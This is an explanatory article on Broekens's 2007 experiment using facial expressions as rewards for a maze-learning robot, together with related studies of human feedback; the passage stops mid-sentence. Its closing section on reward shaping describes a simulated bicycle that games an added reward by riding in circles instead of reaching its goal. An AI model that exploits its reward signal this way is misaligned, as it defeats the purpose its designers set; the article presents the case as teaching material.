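# Joost Broekens on human facial expressions as reward signals for robot learning

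## What idea did Broekens test in 2007?

In 2007 Joost Broekens, then a doctoral researcher in computer science at Leiden University in the Netherlands, tested whether human facial expressions could guide a learning robot, much as parents' expressions help guide young children. A parent's smile encourages a child to continue, and a worried look discourages it. In the test, a person watched a simulated robot on a screen as it searched a small maze for food. Software turned the person's smiles into extra rewards and fearful looks into punishments. The robot reached the food in fewer steps than one that learned without the human.

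Broekens published the work as a chapter called *Emotion and Reinforcement* in *Artifical* [sic] *Intelligence for Human Computing* (2007), edited by Huang, Nijholt and colleagues. An earlier version, written with Haazebroek, came out the same year. The book combines invited papers with revised papers from a conference session in Banff in November 2006 and a workshop in Hyderabad in January 2007. Its editors wanted computers to become social partners of the people around them. They also complained that most research on human expressions still relied on posed ones, and the expressions of Broekens's observer could fairly be called posed too. The experiment appears again as chapter 6 of Broekens's doctoral thesis, *Affect and Learning* (2007), defended on 18 December.

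Broekens works in affective computing, which deals with machines that recognise, interpret or express emotion, and he also studies how people interact with robots. He is now an associate professor at Leiden and heads its Affective Computing and Human Robot Interaction group, according to Leiden University's *Joost Broekens*.

Broekens uses the comparison with parents throughout the chapter and at one point calls the robot a "child". To support it, he cites children with autism, who often have a narrow range of behaviours and also have trouble reading and showing emotion. This is weak support, since two difficulties can occur together without one causing the other, but the experiment does not really need it. The idea also has a practical motive, because people who live or work with robots will want to correct them without special equipment, and people already correct each other with facial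 expressions.

### Learning from reward alone

The robot in the experiment could learn without any human. It used reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Researchers call the learner an agent. At each moment the agent is in some state (for a robot, what its sensors register), it takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. A negative reward works as a punishment. Psychologists have long studied the same kind of learning in animals, which they call instrumental conditioning. For example, a rat that gets food after pressing a lever will press it more often.

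Broekens explains the method with a simulated mouse in a T-shaped maze. The mouse can walk from its starting point up to a junction, with cheese to the left and a room with a loud sound to the right. The cheese gives a reward of 1, the sound gives −1, and walking around gives 0.

Going up from the start brings no immediate reward, but it is the right move because it leads towards the cheese. The agent therefore needs to count later rewards too, giving them less weight the later they come. A discount factor, written γ and usually between 0 and 1, sets how much less. In the mouse example γ is 0.5, so each extra step halves the cheese's value. Eating it is worth 1, turning left at the junction is worth 0.5, and going up from the start is worth 0.25.

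These numbers are Q-values, the agent's estimates of the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines Q(s, a) as the expected sum of discounted rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual way of choosing actions. If the agent has correct Q-values for the best way of acting, it only needs to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

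At first it does not have them. In Q-learning, the standard method that Broekens adapted, the agent can start with all its estimates at zero and correct one of them after every action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available there. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the agent's previous one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent moves its estimate towards the new one. *Learning to Play* (2026), another textbook, classes Q-learning as model-free, which means that the agent can learn without knowing which state each action will lead to.

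Take the mouse again, with α at 0.5, and suppose that it happens to walk straight to the cheese every time. On the first trial (one search for the food) only eating brings a reward, so only the estimate for eating changes, from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial the mouse turns left at the junction and arrives in a state where the best action now has an estimate of 0.5. The new value of turning left is 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.125. The estimates develop like this:

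| | Up from the start | Left at the junction | Eat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After trial 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After trial 2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| After trial 3 | 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| In the long run | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The value of the cheese moves back towards the start by one step per trial and shrinks on the way. This hardly matters in this maze, because the path has only three steps. On a ten-step path, the first step would keep a value of zero until the tenth trial and would then receive about 0.000002. A discount factor of 0.99 would raise that to about 0.0009, which is still tiny, and the value would still take ten trials to arrive. Even these figures are optimistic, since a beginner does not walk straight to the food. Until the first step has some value, the agent has no reason to prefer it to any other.

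Broekens names this as a difficulty for robots in continuous spaces, where a path can consist of a very large number of small movements. With an extra reward along the way, value has fewer steps to pass back through. If someone smiles at the fifth of the ten steps, the value of that step rises at once, and the value of the first step rises on the fifth trial instead of the tenth. Reinforcement learning has other remedies, such as the eligibility trace, a record of the steps that led to a reward, which lets the agent update the whole sequence together. Facial expressions are therefore one of several possible aids, and they appeal mostly because they come naturally to people.

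An agent also has to decide how often to try something new. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate (exploitation), it may settle for a poor route because it never found the good one. If it keeps trying things at random (exploration), it doesn't use what it has learned. A common solution is to explore a lot first and exploit later. Broekens objects that a phase of pure exploration would be too dangerous for any animal, because one stupid action can kill it. The agents in the thesis therefore learn and use their knowledge at the same time.

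Broekens says he chose reinforcement learning partly because it needs no human observer. The 2007 experiment adds an observer to a system that could learn without one.

### What "affect" means here

Psychologists define affect in many ways, and Broekens uses a narrow definition. He treats an emotion as a combination of a tendency to act, a facial expression, a feeling and a judgement of the situation. Affect is only whether that combination is positive or negative. Many psychologists also include arousal, which is how physically activated someone is. A car that overtakes dangerously causes a negative and highly arousing state, while news that one has missed an old friend can spoil a day without much arousal. Broekens ignores arousal, so he counts both states simply as negative.

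Defining affect narrowly, as a mark of whether a situation is good or bad, makes it easy to turn a facial expression into a numerical reward, which can also be positive or negative. The definition also explains why a fearful face can serve as the robot's punishment, even though an angry one might seem more natural. A frightened parent may not disapprove of the child, but fear marks the situation as bad, just as anger does.

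The word "affect" has a different meaning in the earlier chapters of the thesis. There it measures how well the agent itself is doing: the agent compares its recent average reward with its long-term average, and affect is positive when things are going better than usual. Like a mood, it changes slowly, is not about any particular object, and adjusts how the agent learns, for instance how much it explores. In the face experiment, affect is a short-term signal from another being about what is happening now, and the robot receives it as reward. Broekens acknowledges that the chapter on this experiment departs from the earlier definition and keeps only the contrast between positive and negative. His earlier results, such as the finding that both positive and negative affect can benefit learning, are therefore not evidence about smiles as rewards.

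### The EARL framework

The experiment was the first use of a larger piece of software. Broekens called it EARL, for the study of emotion, adaptation and reinforcement learning, and described it as a prototype. It has four parts:

- a recogniser that reads a person's facial expression in real time;
- a reinforcement learning agent that receives the result;
- a slot for a model of emotion, which computes what the agent itself would "feel" from its rewards and other information;
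- a physical robot head that shows an emotion by moving its eyes, eyelids, ears and lips and by changing the colour of its eyes.

With these parts, a researcher can give affect four roles. It can be a reward, as in the face experiment. It can be a perception, another input alongside the walls and food the agent senses, so that the agent has to learn what a smile predicts. It can be an outcome, which the emotion model derives from how the agent's learning is going. It can also control learning, by changing how much the agent explores or how fast it updates its estimates.

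The 2007 experiment used only the recogniser and the learner. Broekens left out the robot head and an emotion model he had already built, which was based on neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory tying many emotions to reward and punishment. Communication therefore ran only from human to robot, apart from what the human could read in the robot's movements. A parent normally sees the child's face as well.

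Broekens suggested that a trained robot could use the complete system to "parent" an untrained one by showing it facial expressions. He wondered whether this would be useful, since robots can send each other a number wirelessly.

### Cobot, an earlier agent that people trained

Other researchers had let people reward an agent before Broekens did. He singles out Cobot, a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users chat and type actions such as hugging or comforting each other. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) describe in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* how Cobot chose from nine actions, including starting a topic, introducing two users and staying silent. Users could type "reward" or "punish" in response. Cobot also treated some social gestures as weaker signals, such as a hug for approval and a spank for disapproval.

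In five months Cobot took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. One user gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked a word game called a roll call. Cobot learned to choose roll calls for this user with a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.22 for random choice.

Yet the average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues attribute this partly to users' changing tastes and partly to users no longer rewarding behaviour once they had got what they wanted, problems that don't arise when the reward is food in a maze.

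Broekens sees three differences between Cobot and his robot. Cobot learned from words, while the robot learns from a human observer who acts as a parent and communicates through emotion. Cobot was a chat program, so the exact timing of rewards mattered less than it does for a robot moving in real time. And Cobot took the initiative only every few minutes, to avoid annoying people, while the robot acts continuously and the observer has to keep up.

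The second and third differences are real. A smile that comes a few seconds late may reward the wrong movement, whereas Cobot could attribute all feedback that arrived before its next action to its previous action. The first difference is less clear, because a typed hug is also an emotional signal, and Isbell and colleagues called Cobot's most dedicated trainers its "parents".

Cobot and Broekens's robot also differed in where their goals came from, though Broekens does not list this difference. Cobot's only task was to please its users, and their feedback was its only reward. Broekens's robot had to find food, and it would have kept learning to do so without human feedback.

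## How did the robot learn from a smile, and what did the experiment find?

### From a face to a number

The observer sat in front of a webcam with nine blue stickers on their face: one on the tip of the nose, two above each eyebrow, one at each corner of the mouth, and one on each lip. Software built on OpenCV, a free computer vision library, tracked the stickers.

The software first learned what the observer's expressions looked like. It prompted the observer to make a neutral, a happy and a frightened face and to press the space bar during each one. Each time, it stored the positions of the stickers relative to the nose, a pattern Broekens calls a prototype.

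During the experiment, the software calculated the distance between the observer's current face and each of the three prototypes, giving some stickers more weight than others. It then converted the three distances into intensities, such as 0.3 neutral, 0.6 happy and 0.1 afraid.

Broekens calls this method crude, but reports that it worked almost perfectly for the three expressions as long as the observer kept their head in about the same position. Measuring from the nose corrects for a head that shifts sideways, but not for one that turns or comes closer to the camera. The task was also easy, because a known person was making three deliberate faces. Natural expressions were much harder to read at the time. In another chapter of the same book, *Modeling Naturalistic Affective States Via Facial, Vocal, and Bodily Expressions* (2007), Karpouzis and colleagues sorted recordings of unacted emotion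 into four classes. They got 67% right from the visual signals alone and 82% when they added the voice.

To turn the intensities into a reward, the robot used only the strongest expression, so 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 counted as "happy". Happy was worth 2, fear −2 and neutral 0, though in one version of the experiment happy was worth 0.5 and fear −0.5. The robot then added this social reward to the environmental reward for the same step. Walking along an empty path earned 0 from the environment, so a smile made the total 2 and a fearful look made it −2.

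This conversion loses a lot of information about how strong an expression is. A broad grin rated 0.95 earns 2, and so does a faint smile rated 0.4 if neutral gets 0.35 and fear 0.25. Broekens acknowledges that a face can at least show how strongly someone approves or disapproves. In the published chapter he adds that negative expressions differ from one another. Fear goes with a tendency to avoid something, while anger is directed at someone, and strong anger might best be read as an order never to do that again. In the experiment, fear stood for every negative expression, though the Dutch summary of the thesis describes the parent's negative look as angry.

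### The maze

The maze was made of square cells 20 units wide, and Broekens suggests thinking of the units as centimetres. Each cell was a wall, a path or food. Food earned a reward of 10, and walls and paths earned 0.

The robot could go forward, turn left, turn right, or go forward while turning left or right. It moved 3 units at a time, so it needed about seven steps to cross a cell. It could face in 16 directions and stand anywhere on the path, so the number of possible situations was practically endless. Broekens kept this complexity because he wanted the results to carry over to real robots.

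The robot sensed the maze only at eight points in a circle around it, each 20 units away, with one always straight ahead. For each point it received three numbers between 0 and 1, which depended on how close the point was to a piece of wall, path or food. It based its decisions entirely on these 24 numbers.

Two places in the maze looked similar, but the robot had to turn left at one and right at the other. If it learned to always turn right, it would walk in circles, and if it learned to always turn left, it would never reach the food. It therefore had to learn to tell the two places apart from small differences in what it sensed.

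### The learner

There were too many possible situations for the robot to keep a table with one Q-value for each situation and action, so Broekens used small neural networks instead. Each network takes in the 24 numbers, passes them through 24 intermediate units and produces a single estimate. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. Since similar inputs give similar estimates, the robot can judge a position it has never been in.

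Each of the five actions had its own network, which estimated that action's Q-value. Another network estimated the value of the situation as a whole, and its output took the place of the highest Q-value in the standard learning rule. After every step, the robot trained the network for the action it had just taken towards a target:

r + γ Q(s′)

As before, r is the reward for the step and s′ is the new situation. The discount factor γ had to be high, at 0.99, because the route took many steps. On a route of ten cells, or about 70 steps, this gives the first step a value of about 5, compared with 10 for the food.

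A discount factor this close to 1 causes trouble in a maze where the robot can go round in circles, because it can collect small rewards again and again. Broekens does not go into the details, but if someone smiled at every step and the robot never left, it could expect a total reward of 2 + 0.99 × 2 + 0.99² × 2 + ... = 200, which is twenty times the value of the food.

Broekens prevented this by keeping the target between the reward just received and the value of the new situation. As a result, no estimate could go beyond the rewards that occurred in the maze. Smiles alone could not raise a place's value above 2, however many the robot received.

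The cap also changes what a single expression does. The table gives the target for a step on an empty path, worked out from Broekens's formula:

| Value of the new situation | Neutral face | Smile (+2) | Fearful look (−2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 2 | −1.01 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 5 | 2.95 |

A smile matters most before the robot has learned that it is on the way to the food. Once the robot values the new situation at 5, a smile adds only 0.05, whereas a fearful look still subtracts 2. Broekens does not discuss this asymmetry, but it means that smiles mainly substituted for the food's value until the robot had learned that value.

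The robot senses almost the same thing after moving 3 units as it did before, so training the networks to raise their estimate for the situation it has just left also raises their estimate for the one it has just entered. Some of the value therefore spreads forwards to the next situation instead of back from the food. To counter this, Broekens also trained the networks after each step to keep their existing estimates for the new situation.

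Broekens gave each action a second network to help the robot with the two similar-looking places. This "negation" network learned the value of not taking the action, and the robot trained it only when taking a different action. For example, when the robot went left at a junction, it learned about both going left and not going right. The robot rated an action by adding the outputs of its two networks. In the published chapter's notation, the second output has a minus sign, so an action apparently lost value when the alternatives turned out well. Broekens reports that the robot learned much less efficiently without the negation networks, though he does not show the results. The robot had 11 networks in total: five for the actions, five for their negations and one for the situation as a whole.

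The robot chose its actions at random, with the probability of each action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's rating. The higher β is, the more strongly the robot favours the highest-rated action. Broekens raised β steadily from 3 in the first trial to 6 in the last, so the robot explored more at the beginning. At trial 20, when β was 3.3, an action rated 0.5 higher than another was about five times as likely to be chosen, and one rated 2 higher was about 700 times as likely. These differences match the two sizes of social reward in the experiment, so even the smaller reward could noticeably change the robot's behaviour once the networks had learned it.

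Over the same 200 trials, Broekens lowered the learning rate of the networks from 0.1 to 0.001. At trial 30 the rate was still about 0.085, so the robot was learning quickly during the human's feedback and just as quickly after it ended.

### When the human took part

Broekens first let the robot learn without a human. A run consisted of 200 trials, and he repeated it 200 times with a new agent each time, which makes 40,000 searches for the food. He then did 15 runs in each of three social settings:

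| Setting | Social reward | Trials with feedback | Reward after feedback ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | 0.5 or −0.5 | 20 to 30 | Food only |
| (b) | 2 or −2 | 20 to 25 | Food only |
| (c) | 2 or −2 | 29 to 45 | Food and a predicted social reward |

Broekens calls the social reward in setting (c) "moderate" in the introduction to the published chapter, but he gives it as 2 or −2 when he describes the method in both the chapter and the thesis.

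The feedback periods were short because giving feedback was exhausting. According to Broekens, two hours of smiling at a screen left a person with burning eyes and painful facial muscles. Counting the first and last trials of each period, the observer took part in 11, 6 or 17 of the 200 trials in a run, or 510 trials over all 45 runs.

Even in those trials, the observer's expression affected the reward in only one cell of the maze, which in Broekens's drawing is the cell where the robot has to turn left. There, the simulation slowed to one action per second so that a person could react. Walking straight across the cell then took about seven seconds, and a smile held throughout would have been added to the reward at every step.

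In setting (c), while the observer was giving feedback, the robot trained another network to predict the social reward from the 24 numbers it sensed. After trial 45 the observer stopped, and the network's prediction replaced the human's reward for the rest of the run. Broekens calls this a learned social reward function. Today it would be called a reward model.

This network predicted the reward from what the robot sensed, without using the action the robot had just taken. It could still distinguish a good turn from a bad one, because the robot sensed different things when facing the food than when facing away.

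### The results

Broekens measured how many steps the robot took to reach the food in each trial, averaged the counts over the runs and smoothed the curves. In all three social settings, the robot needed fewer steps during the feedback period than the robot without a human did at the same stage. He shows the size of the difference only in graphs.

In settings (a) and (b), the gain did not last. The number of steps began to rise again when the feedback stopped, at trial 30 in (a) and trial 25 in (b). It eventually matched that of the robot without a human, despite the stronger reward in (b).

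Broekens's explanation is that the feedback stopped too early. The value of the food had not yet spread back along the whole route to the start, so the robot was still relying on the smiles. After the smiles stopped, the robot kept training its networks on rewards that no longer included them, and the networks gradually lost what they had learned from the smiles.

The table of targets above shows how this could happen. If the situation after the left turn is still worth 0 because the food's value has not reached it, the target for the turn is 2 with a smile and 0 without one, so the robot's preference for the turn fades when the smiles stop. If the food's value has already reached that situation and it is worth 5, the target only drops from 5 to 4.95 when the smiles stop, and the robot keeps turning left.

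In setting (c) the robot kept its advantage after the observer stopped. This fits the explanation, since the predicted reward continued to support the left turn after trial 45. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra network, because the observer in (c) also started later and gave feedback in more trials.

Broekens mentions another remedy, continuing the feedback until the robot has learned the whole route, but he did not test it. He prefers the learned reward function because it takes less of the human's time. He also finds it closer to parenting, because parents do not watch their children constantly and children have to work out for themselves what to do with earlier guidance.

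In the published chapter, Broekens concedes that the robot needed a lot of training for an arguably simple task. He blames the long sequences of steps through situations that look very similar. He expects that rewards along the way would have made a bigger difference in a simpler maze with fewer and more distinct situations.

### Why a face and not a button?

Broekens asks why he did not give the observer separate reward and punishment buttons. He accepts that buttons would have made no difference to the robot, which receives only a number either way. He also says nobody would be surprised that a robot learns faster with an extra reward halfway to the food.

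This considerable concession makes the faster learning almost predictable, since the observer could see the whole maze and gave feedback where the robot had to make an important choice. The remaining question is whether facial expressions can deliver a useful reward in real time, despite recognition errors and human delays. The experiment suggests they can, for one cell of a maze and at one action per second.

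Broekens sees facial expressions as an advantage for the human, who would find it awkward to press a button every time a household robot did something well. An expression also takes more time and effort to produce than a button press, and the person watching sees it develop gradually. He hopes robots will eventually learn from happy or sad faces that people make without meaning to teach, but the observer in his experiment gave feedback on purpose.

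## How strong is the evidence, and what did later studies of faces as feedback find?

Broekens concludes that the robot with a human observer learned "significantly faster", and he calls this "strong evidence" for the potential of emotional communication in reinforcement learning. In scientific writing, "significantly" usually means a statistical test found a difference too large to put down to chance, but the thesis chapter has no such test. It shows average curves but doesn't show how much the individual runs differed.

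The averages are also unequally reliable, because there were 200 runs without a human but only 15 in each social setting. If the runs varied equally in both groups, the averages for any one trial would have to differ by about half a standard deviation (a measure of the spread between runs) before chance became an unlikely explanation. A few bad runs could also change an average a lot, since a robot that walks in circles can take very many steps. If 14 robots need 200 steps each and one needs 2,000, the average is 320. Without the spread, a reader can't tell whether a gap between two curves reflects most of the robots or just one or two.

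Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole effect. The robots needed fewer steps during the feedback period in all three settings, each with its own 15 runs, and in two of them the gain faded after the feedback ended. The direction of the effect is therefore credible, though its size is uncertain.

A bigger problem is that Broekens does not say how many people gave the feedback, or whether he was one of them. If only one person did, the experiment tested all 45 robots with a single teacher. The conditions were also close to ideal for reading a face. Broekens tuned the recogniser to each observer and says he was not trying to build one that worked for everybody. The observer made deliberate expressions, kept their head still and only had to judge what happened in one cell.

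Broekens believed that the results would carry over to physical robots because neural networks can cope with noisy input, but he said this had to be tested. Speed is one obstacle, because the simulation slowed down only in the feedback cell, while a physical robot would have to cover the whole maze in real time. If Broekens's units are taken as centimetres and the robot performs one action per second, it would move at only 3 centimetres per second.

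The evidence that the gain can last is weaker still. It comes only from setting (c), where either the learned reward function or the later end of the feedback could explain the result. The observer stopped 20 trials later than in setting (b), so the food's value had more time to spread back to the start. A control group with feedback from trial 29 to 45 and no predicted reward afterwards would have settled the question.

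### What the reply to the button objection establishes

Broekens accepted that a button would have served the robot just as well, but replied that faces are more natural for people. His experiment didn't test whether faces suit people better, because it only measured the robot. To test that, he would have needed to have people train robots with faces and with buttons, then compare how fast the robots learned, how often the feedback was late or wrong, and how tired the people became. All he reports about the teacher's experience is exhaustion after two hours of smiling, which hardly suggests that faces are easier, though the occasional smiles he had in mind for a household robot would be much less tiring. His reply is still a good reason to study faces as feedback, and two later studies allow some comparison.

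### Learning what an expression means

Broekens had suggested for future work that a robot could learn what an expression means, instead of receiving a fixed reward for every smile. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton built an agent of this kind at the University of Alberta, described in *Face valuing* (2016). In a simulated task inspired by prosthetic arms, the agent had to choose a grip for an object and then move forward to grasp it. The user knew which grip was right and pressed a button when the agent went wrong. Each press gave a reward of −5 and sent the agent back to its starting position. The agent received no other reward, even for a successful grasp.

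The agent's only information was the position of 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, which software located in webcam images without needing stickers on the face. It could not sense the object or its own grip. It started with no built-in interpretation of the user's expressions. When it moved forward while the user looked unhappy, a button press tended to follow, so it learned to assign a low value to moving forward when the user looked that way. Eventually it switched grips until the user looked pleased, and only then moved forward.

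Veeriah and colleagues compared a face-reading agent with one that had no camera. The second agent knew which object and grip it had, and learned from the button alone. In the hardest test, the agents had to grasp 15 objects and never saw the same one twice. The user pressed the button 137.4 times on average with the face-reading agent and 623.6 times with the other, or about 9 and 42 times per object. In simple settings, such as those with two grips, the agent without a camera did better because it could quickly learn the few possible combinations.

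In the hardest test, the agent without a camera was at a severe disadvantage. It recognised each object only by a label, so nothing it learned about one object could help with the next. The correct grip was the one as wide as the object, so an agent that could sense widths might have learned this rule. The face-reading agent never learned which grip suits which object either, and it would have had no guidance if the user had looked away. Broekens's robot, by contrast, used the face to learn a task that it could then do alone.

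All the data came from one well-trained user, whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible. The user was not told which agent was running, though the agent's behaviour may have revealed it. Broekens trained a learning system with facial expressions nine years before Veeriah and colleagues, who do not cite him and write that their work seems to be the first to do so.

### Predicting feedback from the faces of ordinary people

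In a much larger study, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) tested whether software could read feedback from the faces of untrained people. They criticise Broekens for giving each expression a fixed value, for simply adding that value to the environmental reward and for relying on stickers. They repeat his claim that the robot learned significantly faster, without mentioning the missing test.

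Li and colleagues recruited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam and kept the data from 498 of them. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes teaching an agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros. They pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad, while a camera recorded their face. The agent used TAMER, a method of learning from human feedback alone. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the agent. This was not true, because reading faces reliably in real time in a museum was too difficult. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that compared their agent with those of family or friends in the same room.

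Afterwards the researchers trained a neural network to classify whether a person had pressed the good or the bad key, using one second of video from before each key press and one second from after it. They tested it only on people who were not in the training data. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

| What visitors experienced | Key presses predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Neither instruction about faces nor leaderboard | 66% |
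| Instruction to use facial expressions | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Visitors moved their faces more when the researchers had told them that expressions counted, and even more when they were competing. The least expressive group is probably the best guide to everyday use, since those visitors had no special reason to be expressive.

Li and colleagues then replayed the recorded training sessions and replaced each key press with the network's prediction. In the first three groups, the agents did only a little better than agents with random feedback. In the group with both the instruction and the leaderboard, they scored about 10, while agents that learned from the actual key presses scored about 20. Both scores are low for a game in which finishing a level earns 100 points.

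Performance also fell partway through training. The researchers had noticed that visitors began to teach more complicated behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points and interfered with running towards the end of the level. Agents recovered only if they learned from the original feedback, in which the software weighted each key press by how likely it was to refer to each recent action. They did not recover with a plain good or bad signal, even when every signal was correct. Broekens's robot used a similarly coarse signal, since it ignored how strong an expression was.

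In this study, keys worked better than faces, even though the software used each key press to choose which two seconds of video to examine for facial expressions. A robot that relied on faces alone would have to find the right moments itself and ignore smiles about something else. However, visitors pressed the keys much less often as the session went on, as people had in earlier studies. Faces could be useful if they remain informative after people stop pressing keys, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

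### Reactions that people do not intend as teaching

Broekens hoped that robots would eventually learn from implicit feedback, meaning reactions that people show without intending to teach. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, studied such reactions in 17 people, mostly computer science students, who watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned them 6 dollars for each passenger, and lost them 1 dollar for hitting a roadblock and 5 dollars for hitting a parked car. The researchers deliberately made it drive badly, and told participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

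A neural network learned to predict from a person's facial and head movements which of the three events had just happened, with no access to the game. Cui and colleagues then gave it recordings of the same people from sessions not used in training, and used its predictions to rank passengers, roadblocks and parked cars from best to worst. The rankings were better than random (p = 0.0024), meaning that random ranking would do at least this well only about once in 400 experiments.

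The six researchers also tried this themselves, watching the participants' faces next to a version of the game that hid what the objects were. They averaged 0.21 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average result of guessing. The best scored 0.57, and one scored below zero. Spontaneous reactions contain information about success and failure, but people also find it hard to read.

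In a small live test, the taxi used the network's predictions to improve its driving as it went. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers ran the test at home with ten unpaid friends. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi did better than one that drove at random. Cui and colleagues also applied the network to recordings of 14 people watching a robot arm sort rubbish. When they combined all 14 people's reactions, the network's ranking of the robot's attempts agreed fairly well with the correct ranking, scoring 0.70 on the same scale. This suggests that some of what the network had learned about faces was not specific to the taxi game.

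Their analysis of individual gestures found that frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones. Smiles were very common but had no strong connection with either. People may smile out of amusement or frustration, for instance when the taxi crashes yet again. In 2007, Broekens treated smiles as rewards, which worked because his observer smiled on purpose. With spontaneous smiles, the same rule would probably have rewarded many mistakes.

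The frowns and nods typically began about 1.5 seconds after the event. Broekens's robot took one action per second in the feedback cell and added the reward to the current step, so a reaction this late would have rewarded or punished a later step than the one the person was reacting to. An observer who is waiting to give feedback may react faster, and a long smile covers several steps. But spontaneous reactions are brief, and Cui and colleagues gave their network several seconds of video for each event.

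They also found that the reactions to losing 1 dollar and losing 5 dollars looked much alike. Broekens thought a face could at least show how strongly someone approves or disapproves. That may be true of deliberate expressions, but in this experiment individual gestures were little help in telling a small mistake from a large one.

### Brain signals instead of faces

Some researchers have looked for implicit feedback in error-related potentials, brain signals that electrodes on the scalp pick up when people notice an error. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles, with an extra reward that was higher when software detected less sign of an error in a person's brain activity. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% when it received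 detailed hand-designed rewards and 0% when it was rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions. But the recordings came from an older experiment in which 12 people had watched a different robot, so nobody was reacting to this arm. Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, presents the same experiment, so it adds no independent evidence. Recording brain signals also requires a cap with electrodes, whereas much of the appeal of facial expressions is that people need no equipment to make them.

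### When the robot shows emotion to its teacher

In the 2007 experiment the robot showed no emotion, although the EARL software included a robot head for this purpose. Broekens later addressed emotional expression by robots in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*. In that paper, Broekens and Chetouani (2021) argue that people have trouble understanding what a learning robot is doing, partly because it sometimes tries actions other than the one it estimates to be best. If the robot expressed emotions that reflected its learning, they argue, its teacher could follow the process and help.

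They base these emotions on the temporal difference, the quantity in the brackets of the Q-learning formula. The robot shows joy when this quantity is positive, meaning things turned out better than the agent had estimated, and distress when it is negative, meaning they turned out worse. Hope and fear are the anticipation of such changes.

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023), in *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea by having 61 adults teach a NAO, a small humanoid robot, the meaning of three colour words. The robot asked for a colour, the participant named one, and the robot changed its eye colour and asked whether it was right. One group taught a robot without emotions. Another taught a robot that expressed joy, distress, hope and fear through poses and short phrases. A third taught a robot that also explained its hopes and fears, for example by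 saying which colour it was hoping for.

The emotions made almost no difference. The robots learned equally fast, and the participants taught them in much the same way. The researchers measured eight impressions with questionnaires, and only novelty differed after they corrected for multiple comparisons. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the novelty of the robot with emotions at 3.69 and the one without at 3.24. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that such emotions neither help nor hurt in simple tasks. That conclusion is a little too strong, because an experiment with about 20 people per group can easily miss a small or moderate effect.

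They blame the result on the task, which was so simple that participants could see how the learning was going without any emotional signals. The emotions also gave participants no reason to teach differently, since they had to teach all three colours whether or not the robot was afraid of one. And because the participant chose every colour, the robot never did anything on its own that a teacher might want to stop.

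The teacher had little influence on the robot's learning in any case. The researchers had programmed the correct rewards in advance to rule out misunderstandings, so the participant's "yes" or "no" did not train the robot, and only the choice of colours could affect its learning. For future experiments, Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens recommend a more complex task in which the robot acts more independently and the teacher can see from its emotions how to help. The 2007 maze partly fits this description because the robot moved by itself. If it had looked hopeful before a wrong turn, the observer would have known to make a fearful face.

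## How does the experiment relate to reward shaping and RLHF?

In 2007 Broekens treated every smile as a reward, but he was more cautious in a later encyclopedia entry, *Robot Learning from Feedback* (2012). There he gives "interactive reinforcement learning" and "shaping" as other names for this kind of learning. He points out that people who teach robots comment on what the robot has just done, but also encourage it in advance and try to direct its attention, so human feedback "cannot simply be equated with reward". If the observer in 2007 had smiled to encourage the robot before a turn, the software would have rewarded whatever movement the robot was making at the time.

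A robot that recognises human feedback also needs a way to learn from it. Broekens gives the example of a cleaning robot that breaks a vase and sees its user's anger. Its designer could use the anger to reduce the robot's reward, as Broekens had done with fearful looks. The designer could also use it to set or adjust the robot's estimate of the situation's value, which is a forecast of future reward. Broekens considered it unclear which method was best.

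The word "shaping" has two meanings, as Knox and Stone (2009) explain in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. In animal training, it means rewarding closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it usually means adding a reward to the task's own, as Broekens did.

### How an added reward can mislead

An extra reward can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the starting point. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simple version in which the bicycle loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, a step forward gains 2 points in total and a step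 back loses only 1. A circle with equal numbers of both therefore gains points overall, and the bicycle scores highest if it keeps circling and never reaches the goal.

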